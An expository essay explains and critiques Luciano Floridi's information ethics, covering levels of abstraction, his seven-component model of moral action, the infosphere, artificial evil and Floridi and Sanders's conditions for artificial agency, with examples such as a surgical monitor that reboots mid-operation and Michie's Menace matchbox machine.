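# Floridi's Information Ethics: Agent, Receiver, Action and Infosphere

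## The problem information ethics was built to solve

Information ethics is a moral theory that the Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi began to publish in the late 1990s, partly with J. W. Sanders, a computer scientist and colleague at Oxford. Floridi meant it as a foundation for computer ethics, the study of moral problems that computers cause or change, such as intrusion into other people's systems, the copying of software and the loss of privacy. The theory's central idea is that everything that exists has at least some small claim to respect, and that an action is right or wrong partly because of what it does to the things it affects. Floridi calls the whole environment of such things, including their relations and everything that happens among them, the infosphere.

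The road from computer crime to so general a claim runs through a quarrel about what sort of subject computer ethics was.

### A dispute about a new subject

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer and Information Ethics* traces the debate over whether computers create new ethical problems to Old Dominion University in the 1970s. Walter Maner, who taught medical ethics there, noticed in 1976 that ethical questions often became harder when computers were involved, and that some of them looked wholly new. He proposed a new branch of applied ethics called computer ethics. His colleague Deborah Johnson granted that computers gave old problems "a new twist" but denied that they produced new ones, and her 1985 textbook set the field's agenda for more than a decade. Also in 1985, the philosopher James Moor explained that computers raise so many questions because people can adapt them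 to almost any task, which lets them do things that nobody could do before and for which no rules exist. Moor called these gaps "policy vacuums".

Maner (1996), in *Unique Ethical Problems in Information Technology*, counted an ethical problem as new only if computing plays an essential part in it, it exploits some unique property of computers, and it would not have arisen without them. To test a problem, he looked for a comparable case without a computer and checked whether moral intuitions carried over. One of his examples is a hospital system in Washington, D.C., that stored the number of days since 1 January 1900 in a 16-bit word, which could hold no number above 32,767. On 19 September 1989 the count reached 32,768 and the whole system collapsed. Maner observed that a car's odometer also runs out of digits, but the analogy fails because the engine and brakes keep working when it does.

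The breakdown in this example is certainly peculiar, but the moral problem is less clearly so, since any faulty hospital equipment raises the question of how much care its designers owe to patients. Maner's fallback was the weaker view that computers transform some old problems so thoroughly that those problems deserve separate study. He admitted that after fifteen years nobody had assembled a critical mass of issues that would define the field.

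In *Mapping the foundationalist debate in computer ethics*, Floridi and Sanders (2002) divided the debate into five positions. The most pessimistic, the "no resolution approach", held that the dilemmas of computer ethics cannot be solved and that the subject has no foundation. Its evidence came from Donn Parker, who in 1977 asked professionals to judge 47 short cases. As Maner reports, they were still divided after exhaustive discussion. In one case a police clerk passed arrest records to a company as a favour, and nine of the 33 people who analysed it saw no ethical issue. Floridi and Sanders replied that disagreement does not prove that a question has no answer.

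Floridi and Sanders associated the "professional approach" with Donald Gotterbarn. It confined computer ethics to the training and conduct of people who build computer systems. They valued the codes of conduct that came out of it, but pointed out that problems of privacy and access affect everyone in an information society. They called Maner's position "radical" and objected that a unique topic does not make a unique discipline. Abortion, for example, is a specific moral problem, but medical ethics may still handle it by adapting older theories. They called Johnson's position "conservative" and complained that she never settled which existing theories to apply, and that she ruled out in advance that the new cases might contribute something to moral theory. This left the "innovative approach", on which computer ethics stays in contact with the rest of ethics and also gives rise to a new general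 theory, information ethics. Floridi and Sanders were themselves parties to the dispute, and their classification leads to their own position. Still, their objection to the conservative position identifies the real issue, which is whether existing theories can handle the new cases.

### Why the older theories seemed to fit badly

Floridi had argued three years earlier that they could not do it easily. In *Information ethics*, Floridi (1999) wrote that most philosophers looked down on computer ethics as "Carpentry Ethics", the practical rules of a trade. He distinguished microethics from macroethics. A microethics is practical, professional and tied to one field, like a code of conduct for programmers. A macroethics, such as utilitarianism or Kant's ethics of duty, is theoretical and applies in any field. If Johnson was right, computer ethics was a microethics that borrowed its principles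 from an older macroethics.

One of Floridi's examples was Kant's ethics, from which he took two tests: whether you would accept the action if you were on the receiving end, and whether you could want everyone to act on the same principle. He argued that both tests concern dealings among human beings, so they offer little help with vandalism, or with a computer crime against a bank that has no obvious human victim. They also fail with an intruder who treats breaking into systems as a game. Floridi wrote that "the hacker can be a perfect Kantian", because such a person may sincerely want everyone else to play by the same rules and so pass the second test.

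Theories that judge actions by their consequences face other obstacles. An action carried out through a computer may leave no perceptible trace. One person's contribution may be a tiny part of a much larger process, and the environment changes so fast that the total effect is often impossible to forecast. Contract theories derive moral rules from terms that self-interested people would accept, which works only if the parties are roughly equal in strength. A skilled intruder who is unlikely to be caught can rationally opt out. Floridi added that focusing only on human action tempts people to attribute intentions to computers or blame them for errors, and that either habit weakens people's sense of their own responsibility.

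Several of these points are weaker than the others because they describe how wrongdoers feel rather than what the theories imply. A utilitarian can hold that an intrusion is wrong even if the intruder feels no responsibility for it. A Kantian can answer that the hacker has misdescribed the act, because the system's owners never agreed to play. Consequences were also hard to forecast long before computers. Floridi claimed only to sketch the problems, and concluded that the standard theories "may well be inadequate". These problems raise some doubt about Johnson's position but do not refute it. The case for a new theory depends more on the other half of Floridi's argument, about where moral attention should begin.

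### From the agent to the receiver

Every action connects an agent, which starts it, with a receiver, which it affects. (Floridi usually calls the receiver the "patient".) Moral theories differ over which part of this relation they examine first. Virtue ethics begins with the agent and considers, for instance, what acting bravely does to a person's character. Consequentialism, contract theory and the ethics of duty begin with the action, so Floridi calls them "action-oriented". He groups all four as "standard" theories because they centre on human beings who choose and act; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the older theories "agent-based". All of them put the receiver second. Floridi allows one partial exception, John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing what place they will have in it, so each has to imagine being the receiver.

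Medical ethics, bioethics and environmental ethics start instead from the receiver of the action, perhaps a newborn baby, a person with dementia, an animal or a forest, and work out what others owe it from its nature and well-being. Floridi describes these as philosophies of the victim and the standard theories as philosophies of the wrongdoer. But a consequentialist can care about receivers as much as any environmentalist does, and Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, counted the suffering of animals. Floridi's contrast therefore works better as a claim about where moral explanation starts than as a claim about whom each theory can protect.

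Floridi then looked for what the case studies in computer ethics had in common, and found a consistent concern with what happens to information and to the environment that contains it. On this reading, computer ethics belongs beside environmental ethics but concerns a different environment. Life-centred environmental ethics rests on the worth of life and the badness of suffering. *Information Ethics, its Nature and Scope* derives Floridi's theory from it by replacing "life" with "existence" and "suffering" with "entropy". By entropy he means the destruction or corruption of any entity, not the entropy of physics. A painting, a database or a stone can then itself be a receiver, with a claim that other considerations may outweigh. Even the land ethic of the American conservationist Aldo Leopold, which includes soils and waters in the moral community, leaves out artefacts, an omission Floridi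 regards as a remaining bias.

One can put receivers first and still refuse the substitution. Someone who worries about a leaked medical file usually worries about the person whose illness it records, which is already a concern for a receiver, but a human one. To make the wider reading possible, Floridi needed a way to describe persons, files and stones in the same terms, and he found one in computer science.

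### Levels of abstraction

The method of abstraction, which Floridi developed with Sanders, borrows from formal methods, the branch of computing that uses discrete mathematics to specify how systems behave. The idea can be understood without mathematics, and Floridi introduces it with an overheard conversation. Anne, a collector, says that "it" has an anti-theft device, stays in a garage when not in use and has had only one owner. Ben, who tinkers in his spare time, says that the engine is not the original one, that someone has recently repainted the body and that the leather is very worn. Carole, an economist, says that the old engine consumed too much, that the market value is stable and that spare parts are expensive. The eavesdropper never learns what they are discussing, which could be a car, a motorcycle or even a plane.

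Floridi calls the unnamed thing the system. Each speaker considers it through a different set of features, called observables. An observable is an "interpreted typed variable", meaning a variable together with the kind of value it can take and a statement of which feature of the system it stands for. For example, the number of past owners is an observable whose values are whole numbers. Observables don't have to be visible or tangible, since the system may be abstract or fictional. A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables, and a description of the system at that level is a model of it.

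| Speaker | Point of view | Observables |
|---|---|---|
| Anne | owner | security, method of storage, owner history |
| Ben | mechanic | condition of engine, outer body and interior |
| Carole | insurer | running cost, market value, maintenance cost |
| Delia | buyer | all of Anne's and Carole's, and some others |

Delia joins the conversation late. Her set contains everything in Anne's, along with features that Anne's leaves out, so Delia's level is lower, or more concrete, and Anne's is higher, or more abstract. Not all levels can be ranked this way. Anne's and Ben's sets have no member in common, so neither level is higher than the other.

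The choice of a level of abstraction fixes the types of thing that a theory recognises, and the model then adds particular instances. Floridi compares this to choosing a car. Deciding on a Volkswagen Polo assumes that there are cars of that kind, and buying one commits the buyer to a particular car. Moral philosophers often choose a level without mentioning it. If the only observables that bear on moral standing are life and the capacity to suffer, a stone cannot count as a receiver, whatever anyone does to it. At an informational level, every entity appears as a package of data and operations, so the stone counts as a receiver, along with the person and the file.

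In *The Ethics of Information*, Floridi (2013) denies that this makes morality depend on whichever description one prefers. He argues that people choose levels of abstraction for a purpose, and that some levels serve the purpose better than others. A telephone number can be written with or without its country code, but a string of letters will not do. The reply is fair, but it means that the choice of level has to be justified by the purpose. A chemist can truthfully describe a person as roughly 70 per cent water, but that description is useless for ethics. The method of abstraction can expose what a moral theory has assumed about its subject matter, but it cannot establish that the informational level is the right one for morality. To establish that, Floridi needs a separate argument that existence as such has value.

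### The main texts, and two other uses of the name

The theory took shape over about fifteen years. Floridi's *Information Ethics*, a paper for the ETHICOMP conference in Rotterdam in March 1998, already contains the remark about carpentry and the turn towards the receiver. The journal version followed in 1999, as did a first paper with Sanders, on entropy as a form of evil. The two then wrote "Artificial Evil and the Foundation of Computer Ethics" (2001) and "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" (2004), on when something without a mind can count as a moral agent. Floridi's main defence of the claim that every entity has some value, "On the Intrinsic Value of Information Objects and the Infosphere", is in a 2002 journal volume, though his own bibliographies date it 2003. "Information Ethics, its Nature and Scope" circulated from 2006 and came out in a Cambridge collection in 2008. It is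 the most accessible overview and includes replies to six common misunderstandings. The 2013 book reworks most of this material into sixteen chapters. Along the way, "information objects" became "informational entities", and Anne, Ben and Carole became Alice, Bob and Carol.

Floridi traces the name "information ethics", which others used before him, to library and information science in the 1980s, where it covered the confidentiality, reliability, quality and use of information. Information in that sense is content that people need, and the moral questions are who can get it and whether it is accurate. In Floridi's theory, information is what things themselves consist of when described at the informational level. If information is only a resource, a hacker who enters a system and uses nothing can argue that no misuse took place. For Floridi, the unauthorised entry is itself wrong because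 of what it means for someone else's informational environment.

The other namesake is the work of Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who created cybernetics in the 1940s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits him with founding the field, although he never named it. He too thought of human beings as patterns of information, "whirlpools in a river of ever-flowing water". But his ethics is about human flourishing and the freedom, equality and benevolence that a society needs for people to flourish. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Computer and Information Ethics*, Wiener uses information and entropy in the physicist's sense and his universe has no immaterial things, whereas Floridi's does, and only in Floridi's theory do rivers, databases and stones have "rights" that others ought to respect.

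## How Floridi models a moral situation

At the informational level of abstraction, a person, a file and a stone all appear as packages of data and operations, so Floridi can describe any action as an exchange between such packages. In *Artificial Evil and the Foundation of Computer Ethics*, Floridi and Sanders write the basic relation as M(a, p), where *a* is the agent, or several agents acting together, and *p* is the patient or patients. M is the action, a series of messages that starts with *a* and changes the state of *p*. The patient then reacts by its own rules and may change further, send messages back, or both.

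Floridi and Sanders intend the relation M(a, p) to cover every action, whether or not it has moral weight. A child waking a cat and an earthquake cracking a wall both fit it. The relation therefore specifies only what someone must identify to judge an action, not which actions matter morally.

### Why "patient" is a poor word

Floridi calls whatever an action affects the "patient" because that is the standard philosophical term, although the word suggests passivity. Floridi and Sanders remark in a footnote that the patient is "hardly ever a passive receiver of an action" and that "reagent", the chemical term for a substance that takes part in a reaction, would be a better name. Floridi repeats the remark in *On the Intrinsic Value of Information Objects and the Infosphere* and adds that a one-way model of cause and effect is often far too simple.

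Floridi and Sanders argue that receivers are not passive, and that a message produces a bad state only by interacting with the receiver's own ways of reacting. Suppose, to add an example, that a host serves peanuts to two guests and one of them has an allergy. The same act feeds one guest and endangers the other. The harm therefore depends on the guest as well as the act, though this doesn't move the blame to the guest with the allergy.

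Elsewhere the terms come from communication. In *Information Ethics is a non-standard Ethics*, Floridi and Sanders (1999) call the two sides of an action its "receiver" and "transmitter". Floridi uses the same pair in *Information Ethics, its Nature and Scope*, and in the preface to the 2013 book explains patients as "receivers" and agents as "senders". "Receiver" is plainer than "patient", but it has much the same weakness, since a radio receiver only picks up what a transmitter sends out.

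### The pawn and the informational entity

Floridi took the idea of a self-contained thing that reacts by its own rules from object-oriented programming. Programmers used to think of a program mainly as a procedure that turns input data into a result. Object-oriented programming starts with the things the program has to handle, such as a button in a window, a customer or a share on the stock exchange. Each of these "objects" holds its own data (attributes) and the routines for what it can do (methods). Objects affect one another by sending messages, each of which triggers one of the receiving object's methods.

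Floridi's illustration is a pawn in chess. Its attributes include its colour and its position on the board. Its methods are three rules:

- It moves forward one square at a time, with the option of two on its first move.
- It captures only diagonally forward.
- When it reaches the far side of the board, it can become any piece except a king.

Floridi's model also uses two other ideas from programming, encapsulation and inheritance. Encapsulation means that other objects can reach a pawn's data only through its approved methods. A chess program built this way can change the pawn's square only through a move that the pawn's rules allow, not by editing the pawn's record directly. Inheritance means that an object has the features of the more general class it belongs to. For instance, players can capture any piece except the king, so they can capture any pawn.

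None of this depends on the pawn's material. If someone loses the wooden piece and puts a cork on its square, the game goes on as before. Floridi concludes that the real pawn is an "information object" and that the wood is only a placeholder.

A cork can replace a pawn in chess because the rules of the game define everything that a pawn is. No rules define a painting or a person in this way, and nobody would accept a cork in exchange for either. Floridi claims only that Mary, the person in his examples, shares some properties with a digital customer profile at the informational level, and he adds that this does not make her only an information object. The pawn example shows that data and rules can capture what matters about a thing in a game, but it does not show that they capture anything that matters morally about Mary.

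An informational entity is a discrete package of data and operations. The data give its state, unique identity and attributes, and the operations determine how it behaves and reacts. The entity lasts long enough to undergo changes and may consist of simpler entities. Operations require no programmer or purpose, so a stone qualifies because it has a mass and a shape and cracks under a hammer.

Floridi does not use "information" to mean the quantity that engineers measure in bits, or content such as emails and encyclopaedia articles. He writes that his theory is "not an ethics of the BBC news".

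### The seven components

Agent, receiver and action are the first three parts of a fuller model. Floridi (1999), in *Does Information Have a Moral Worth in Itself?*, adds four more, and the later papers keep all seven:

1. The agent, which starts the process.
2. The receiver, which the process affects and which reacts to it.
3. The action, a series of messages that changes the receiver's state.
4. The shell, which is the agent's personal world of information, including values, prejudices, habits, phobias and memories.
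5. Factual information about the situation, at least some of which is available to the agent.
6. The infosphere, which is the general environment of agent and receiver, including their culture, family, finances and working conditions.
7. The envelope, which is the region of the infosphere, in space and time, where the action takes place.

The names "shell" and "envelope" come from engineering. In an operating system, the shell is the part users interact with. A robot's envelope is the space its moving parts can reach.

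The shell stands between the agent and the facts, screening the agent from the full impact of the surroundings and making some features of the situation stand out. If two nurses read the same chart, for example, the one who once missed an infection may notice the fever first. Floridi adds that a shell changes over time, can include elements from other people's shells, and may be only partly known to and controlled by its owner. It can therefore include inherited prejudice and motives that people do not recognise in themselves.

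Floridi describes factual information as the only component that stays the same when the level of abstraction changes. People speak of the facts of a situation whether they describe Mary as a person or as an information object. Facts do seem to play the same role at each level, but which facts there are seems to change. For example, a description of Mary as a person can include the fact that she is frightened, but a description that cannot represent feelings leaves it out.

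In his 1999 paper, Floridi requires an agent to have some factual information but not knowledge, which also includes understanding and would be too much to demand. He concludes that some apparent moral dilemmas are not real ones, because the person involved has too little information or freedom for the action to count as moral or immoral.

That paper was written with a human agent in mind. Its diagram gives a moral agent some degree of freedom, rationality, information and power, each greater than 0 and at most 1, and human beings fall short of 1 on every scale. It also lists the agent as fully conscious. Floridi and Sanders later devised tests for agency that do not require consciousness, so the model now has to cover agents it was not designed for.

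Another diagram in the same paper shows the logical order of an action in 25 steps. The shell filters factual information from the situation, and the agent uses the filtered information to make a choice and then a decision. The decision starts the information process, which affects the receiver. The last steps lead from the receiver back to the envelope and the infosphere.

The seven components reduce fairly easily to four: agent, receiver, action and infosphere. The shell goes into the agent, since Floridi says it is really part of the agent's nature and he separates it only for convenience. The envelope goes into the infosphere because it is a region of it. Factual information can go there too, but less neatly, because Floridi defines it partly by its availability to the agent. The four-part model therefore blurs the difference between what was true, what the agent could have found out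 and what got through the agent's shell. Judging whether an agent deserves blame requires restoring that difference. Floridi and Sanders sometimes shorten the model further to agent, action and patient, which leaves out the surroundings.

### How effects spread

A message rarely stops at its first target. Floridi compares it to a vector, which has a direction and a force, rather than to an on/off switch. Once the agent releases the message, the agent almost immediately loses control of its effects, which then extend through time and space as a "gradually decreasing continuum".

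Programmers use "propagation" for an operation that passes from object to object along the links between them. For instance, a command to copy a document also copies its paragraphs. Floridi applies the term to moral actions and allows that a message may change in direction and force as it passes between objects. His example is an abused child who becomes an abuser as an adult.

The example fits badly with the claim that effects gradually decrease, because the harm in the second generation may be as great as in the first, or greater if there are several victims. It is safer to say that effects often decrease, but not always. This matters because Floridi limits the basic model to receivers that the action affects directly. He does so for convenience, which is not a moral reason to ignore people further along the chain, so whoever applies the model has to decide how far to follow the effects.

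Propagation also explains why every component can become a receiver. "Receiver" is the name of a role, not of a kind of thing, and any of the seven can fill it:

- An agent is its own receiver when repeated acts, each fairly harmless, turn into a vice.
- The abused child's shell changes, and the effects of the abuse later pass through it to others.
- Someone who falsifies a record acts on factual information.
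- A person who intercepts a letter acts on somebody else's message.
- The envelope changes with almost any action inside it, and the infosphere changes with it.

Of these cases, Floridi needs the message most for his theory. He holds that only messages, not objects, can be bad in themselves, so he has to allow that people may rightly prevent, stop or alter a message.

This appears to conflict with Floridi's claim, also in the 1999 paper, that all the components except agent and receiver have an instrumental value in connection with the action. The two claims are compatible if they concern different actions. A medical record is an instrument when a surgeon consults it and a receiver when a clerk enters the wrong blood group in it. But the fact that anything can be a receiver does not settle whose claims come first. Most people would say the clerk's error matters because of the patient, and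 the model permits that answer without requiring it.

### The monitor that reboots during surgery

Floridi and Sanders briefly mention a case that illustrates all of this. A computer-based monitor reboots during surgery because its software is not fully compatible with other programs in use. The patient is at increased risk until the monitor is running again. They use the case as an example of an evil that is neither simply natural, like a flood, nor immediately moral, like a deliberate attack.

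The table applies all seven components to the case. Only the middle column comes from Floridi and Sanders. The details in the right-hand column and the decision to treat the monitor as the agent are invented.

| Component | Given by Floridi and Sanders | Added for illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | A computer-based monitor | It tracks heartbeat and blood pressure |
| Receiver | The surgical patient | A man under general anaesthetic |
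| Action | The reboot | The screen is blank for 40 seconds |
| Shell | Nothing | Alarm limits and start-up settings from the manufacturer |
| Factual information | The software is not fully compatible with other programs in use | An error log shows two similar clashes in the previous week |
| Infosphere | Nothing | The hospital, its suppliers and its rules for approving software |
| Envelope | The surgery, during the reboot period | The operating theatre, its staff and its equipment |

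For 40 seconds during the reboot, nobody can see the blood pressure of the man on the table. This changes his situation even if he comes to no harm. Floridi and Sanders count a message as damaging if it can damage its receiver, so the increased risk is enough to make the reboot open to moral assessment.

The shell is the part of the model that fits worst. A monitor has no phobias or memories of past wrongs, and its alarm limits at best loosely resemble a person's values. But they perform the same function, because they determine which changes in the man's condition trigger an alert to the staff. Someone who finds the comparison forced can leave the shell empty and keep the other six components.

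Choosing a different agent changes the description of the situation. Suppose that a record-keeping program sent the monitor a request that the monitor could not process. The program is then the agent and the monitor is the receiver. The monitor is also a true reagent, because its own way of handling errors led to the reboot. Or suppose that a technician installed the record-keeping program the day before without reading the error log. The technician is then the agent, with a full shell that may include a habit of trusting new software, and the log is factual information that was available but never used. Each description is accurate, and nothing in M(a, p) makes any of them preferable. The version with the technician is the most useful for deciding whom to blame, and the version with two programs is the most useful for preventing another reboot.

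The effects continue after the screen comes back on. The anaesthetist may stop trusting the monitor, which is a change in a shell. The hospital may rewrite its rules for approving software, and other hospitals may copy them. Here a harmful event leads to a beneficial one, which Floridi allows for in his remark about changes of direction.

### Resource, product and target

Floridi uses the seven components to analyse a single action. In *Information Ethics, its Nature and Scope*, he instead examines what an agent does with information. He wanted to reconcile researchers who used the name "information ethics" for different things, so he sorted their work with a diagram of three arrows, which he calls the resource-product-target model. An agent uses some information as a resource, generates other information as a product, and in doing so affects an informational environment, the target.

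A juror who weighs evidence uses information as a **resource**. The moral questions are whether the information is available, accessible and accurate. More information is not always better. For example, an examiner marks papers more fairly without knowing the students' names. Floridi reports that Van den Hoven broadly defended this approach to information ethics in 1995 as one perspective among others, and that Mathiesen presented a version of it in 2004 as the only correct one.

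**Product.** People also produce information, and can do so badly. Lying, libel, plagiarism, advertising and propaganda belong here.

An action can have information as its **target** when it affects an informational environment, regardless of what information the agent used or produced. Floridi's examples include breaches of privacy, the burning of libraries, computer viruses and censorship.

Floridi admits two faults in the model. It is too simple, because many problems involve more than one arrow. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago's false testimony is a product for Iago and a resource for Othello, who relies on it. Censorship restricts people both as users and as producers of information, and deliberate misinformation involves all three arrows. The model is also not inclusive enough, because some problems arise from how the arrows interact and don't clearly belong to any one of them. Floridi's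 examples are constant surveillance and the ownership of information, including copyright and patents.

Floridi therefore treats the model as a temporary aid, to be discarded once it has served its purpose. He thinks a better theory has to bring the three arrows together, consider the whole cycle of information, and analyse everything involved, including the agent, as an informational entity inside the infosphere. The revised diagram places the agent within the infosphere, along with the resources, the products and the target, whereas the original showed the agent acting on it from outside.

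The two faults support this last step less strongly than the others. Iago's testimony and the problem of copyright are reasons to want a theory that considers all the arrows at once, but Floridi says that other approaches could share that aim and the concern with the whole cycle. Surveillance gives some reason to move the agent inside, since a person under observation is a source of data as well as a user of it. But people can appear in records without being informational entities themselves. Floridi acknowledges that the step changes the meaning of "information" from content that someone can know to a thing that exists. The argument for that change has to come from elsewhere in his theory.

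The cycle itself is easier to accept. Floridi lists its stages as creation, elaboration, distribution, storage, protection, use and possible destruction. In the operating theatre, a sensor creates a blood-pressure reading, software processes it, the monitor displays it, the anaesthetist uses it and the hospital stores it. The reboot interrupts distribution, so the reading, even if accurate, never reaches the anaesthetist.

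In *Ethics after the Information Revolution*, Floridi gives a longer list in three groups. Information first occurs when someone discovers, designs or writes it. People or machines then process and manage it, for instance by collecting, checking, sorting, storing and transmitting it. Finally, they use it to explain, plan, decide or teach. The list does not mention protection or destruction, but each group ends with "etc.", so it is open-ended. The shorter list suits Floridi's ethics better because it includes the stage at which information ceases to exist. Both lists describe the life of a piece of information, not the lifecycle of an AI system, which runs from the product's design to its retirement.

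### Two senses of "infosphere"

Floridi formed the word "infosphere" on the model of "biosphere", the region of the planet that supports life. Since the late 1990s, he has defined it in much the same way, as the environment of all informational entities and whatever happens among them. How much it covers depends on what counts as an informational entity, and his usage varies on this point.

In the narrower sense, the infosphere is the environment in which information circulates. It contains databases and networks, but also libraries, paper files and conversations, and Floridi insists that cyberspace is only one of its regions. Floridi and Sanders at one point narrow it further, equating it with "the digital environment", and in the same paper they place human beings outside cyberspace, with the screen and keyboard as its frontier. Floridi's 1999 warning that people easily treat the infosphere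 as a dream-like place where their actions have no real effects also makes more sense if the infosphere means computer networks rather than the universe.

In its wider sense, "infosphere" means the universe. *Information Ethics, its Nature and Scope* states that whatever is not in the infosphere "is something that cannot be". The infosphere includes stars, stones, future generations and dead civilisations.

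Floridi does not always separate the two senses of "infosphere" when he argues for the theory. In the paper on intrinsic value, he wrote that the emergence of the infosphere, a new environment where people spend much of their lives, explains the need to widen the circle of moral concern. An environment that emerged recently cannot be the whole of reality. The corresponding sentence in *Information Ethics, its Nature and Scope* uses "cyberspace" instead, which removes the ambiguity. It also makes a gap in the argument easier to see, since the growth of cyberspace is not an obvious reason to respect inanimate objects such as stones.

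*Ethics after the Information Revolution* connects the two senses through a forecast. Floridi pointed to radio tags thinner than paper, which give an object a unique identity that a computer can read, and cited a prediction that annual production would reach 33 billion by 2010. He argued that as more objects exchange data, people will stop separating life online from life offline and will understand the world in informational terms, so that "infosphere" will mean the same as "Being". The tags are evidence about technology, and perhaps about how people will think in the future. But the theory requires that a stone belong to the infosphere even before anyone tags it, and the tags cannot show that.

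The wider sense rests on the informational level of abstraction. If everything can appear as a package of data and operations, everything fits the definition of the infosphere. Floridi often claims only this, as when he says that the contents of the infosphere are "accessed and modelled informationally". But in the preface to the 2013 book, he writes that "reality is the totality of information", which sounds like a claim about what the world is, not just how to describe it.

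Rafael Capurro, in *On Floridi's Metaphysical Foundation of Information Ecology*, objects to the stronger claim. Capurro accepts that the digital is now the prevailing perspective from which people understand things, but takes no position on the ultimate nature of reality. He agrees with Floridi that reality is not ultimately digital, but he thinks Floridi replaces the doctrine that it is with an "informational Platonism" that is just as metaphysical. His objection is strong against the sentence in the preface but much weaker against the claim that an informational description is always possible, which Capurro could accept without giving up his own position.

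Most of the model needs only the narrower sense of the infosphere, as the world of records, signals and their users. That sense is enough to understand the three arrows, the information cycle, the case of the monitor, and ordinary problems of computer ethics such as privacy and intrusion. Floridi needs the wider sense for his claims that every action takes place inside the infosphere and that a mountain can be a receiver in its own right. Because the narrower infosphere is part of the wider one, a reader can accept it without accepting the rest.

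## What can count as an agent

Something in the infosphere has to start the action, whichever sense of "infosphere" a reader accepts. In the basic relation M(a, p), almost anything can do this, including an earthquake. Floridi and Sanders used this broad notion of an agent in 2001 and narrowed it three years later, so that it still covered people, companies and some software but not earthquakes. They wanted to describe the harm that machines do without attributing minds to the machines or assuming that a human is to blame in every case.

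### Evil without a wrongdoer

Philosophers traditionally distinguish moral evil, such as war and torture, which people cause, from natural evil, such as earthquakes and disease, which they do not. Floridi and Sanders call any action evil if it can damage its receiver severely and unnecessarily, so the term covers much that people would ordinarily call a mishap. For them, an agent is evil only in a derivative sense, if it regularly produces such actions.

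Earlier generations could do little about a flood or a famine, but as people gain power over nature, more such harms count as moral rather than natural evil. Floridi and Sanders remark that most of the ten plagues of Egypt, and any future death from smallpox, would now count as moral evils because human negligence would be to blame. If nothing else changed, natural evil would slowly shrink. But modern societies also produce misfortunes that fit neither category, such as a monitor that reboots during surgery, or the death of an innocent person because traffic delayed the ambulance. Floridi and Sanders call these "artificial evil", and to explain them they sort agents by origin and autonomy.

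| | Natural | Artificial |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | person, animal, angel, god, extraterrestrial | webbot, expert system, software virus, robot |
| Heteronomous | flood, earthquake, nuclear fission | traffic, inflation, pollution |

In this 2001 paper, an autonomous agent has some control over its own states, senses and responds to its environment, and pursues its own goals without direct intervention from others. A heteronomous agent lacks this independence. Moral evil comes from a natural, autonomous agent who is responsible for it, and artificial evil comes from any artificial agent, autonomous or heteronomous. All other evil is natural, including the harm healthy people do when they unknowingly spread a disease.

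Since people make artificial agents, artificial evil may be only moral evil that people commit indirectly. Floridi and Sanders accept this for the heteronomous kind, such as pollution, which extends what people do. They reject it for autonomous artificial agents, because the maker does not fix the rules that such an agent later follows. They compare makers to parents, who may share the blame for a child's misdeed but do not normally inherit it. They think makers are even less responsible when software makes random choices, since a person who hands over a coin is hardly responsible for what others decide by tossing it.

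Both comparisons understate the makers' responsibility. Unlike parents, the makers of artificial agents specify, test and sell what they produce. Floridi and Sanders also liken artificial agents to pets, but an owner who lets a dangerous dog run loose is usually responsible if it bites someone. A hospital manager who tossed a coin to decide which patients to treat would be responsible for choosing that method. Still, there must be cases in which a program does harm even though everyone took reasonable care. That harm would not be human wrongdoing, though it would be odd to call it natural.

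The philosopher John Kekes denied that evil can lack a culprit in this way. On his view, evil actions reflect badly on whoever does them, even if that agent did not choose freely or understand the choice. This view requires giving up the principle that "ought" implies "can", which exempts people from blame for what they could not help. Floridi and Sanders kept the principle, so they had to accept that an agent can do evil without being to blame.

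### Three conditions for agency

The account needed a notion of agency that did not presuppose a mind. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) fixed a level of abstraction and described how a system must behave at that level to count as an agent, rather than defining agency for all purposes. If the only observable is that something starts a change, a person and an earthquake look alike, so this level is too high.

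They treat an agent as a transition system, which consists of a set of states and the transitions that lead from one state to another. Its state at any moment is the set of values that its observables have at the chosen level. A transition that takes input from the environment or sends output to it is external, and any other transition is internal. An agent has to meet three conditions:

- It is interactive, which means that it and its environment can act on each other.
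- It is autonomous, which means that it can change state without responding directly to an interaction. It therefore needs at least two states.
- It is adaptable, which means that its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

The last two conditions differ in what the system can change. Let *s* be the current state, *i* the input and *r* the rule, so that the next state is *r*(*s*, *i*). An autonomous system can move to a new *s* without any *i*, while an adaptable system can acquire a new *r* because of the inputs it has received.

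Floridi and Sanders test the conditions on things that an observer watches through a video camera for about 30 seconds. A rock meets none of them. A pendulum is autonomous but neither interactive nor adaptable, and a thermostat is interactive and adaptable but not autonomous. A human being meets all three. If the observer watched for longer, the rock would count as interactive, because the observer could see it erode.

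Their most instructive example is Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that the British computer scientist Donald Michie described in 1961. It consists of about 300 matchboxes, one for each position in which it may have to move. Coloured beads in each box stand for the possible moves, and the operator draws one at random. If Menace loses, the operator removes the bead drawn for each of its moves. After a draw, the operator puts back two beads of the same colour for each one drawn, and after a win, four. Bad moves gradually disappear from the boxes until Menace never loses.

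Whether Menace is an agent depends on the level of abstraction. An observer of a single game sees an interactive and autonomous system but has no evidence that it adapts. An observer of a whole tournament can tell from the results that its way of choosing moves has changed, so at that level Menace is an agent. Someone who opens the boxes sees beads going in and out according to a fixed procedure. At this lowest level, the number of beads is part of the state *s* and the rule *r* never changes, so Menace is not adaptable and therefore not an agent.

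### A killer and a healer in hospital

Floridi and Sanders define a moral agent as an agent that can perform actions capable of causing moral good or evil. The definition leaves open whether to judge those actions by their results or by the intentions behind them.

To show that some machines qualify as moral agents, Floridi and Sanders describe two figures, H and W, whom an observer watches through a hospital security camera. Both record facts about a patient's health and update their states accordingly. Both also make flexible decisions of their own, for instance about the room's temperature, and revise their procedures based on which treatments have worked. Then H kills the patient and W cures her. One is a human and the other is an artificial agent, but they do not say which. Floridi and Sanders argue that anyone who cannot tell H and W apart should count both as moral agents.

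The camera example succeeds only if the camera records everything relevant to moral agency, which critics of the theory deny. Two things can look alike on film and still differ in important ways, as salt and arsenic do.

### How good is good enough?

Something can be a moral agent without being morally good. Floridi and Sanders judge an agent's goodness with a threshold function, which takes the values of all the observables at the chosen level of abstraction and returns a single value. People agree in advance on a tolerance *t*. The agent is morally good if the function's value never exceeds *t*, and morally evil if some action pushes the value above *t*.

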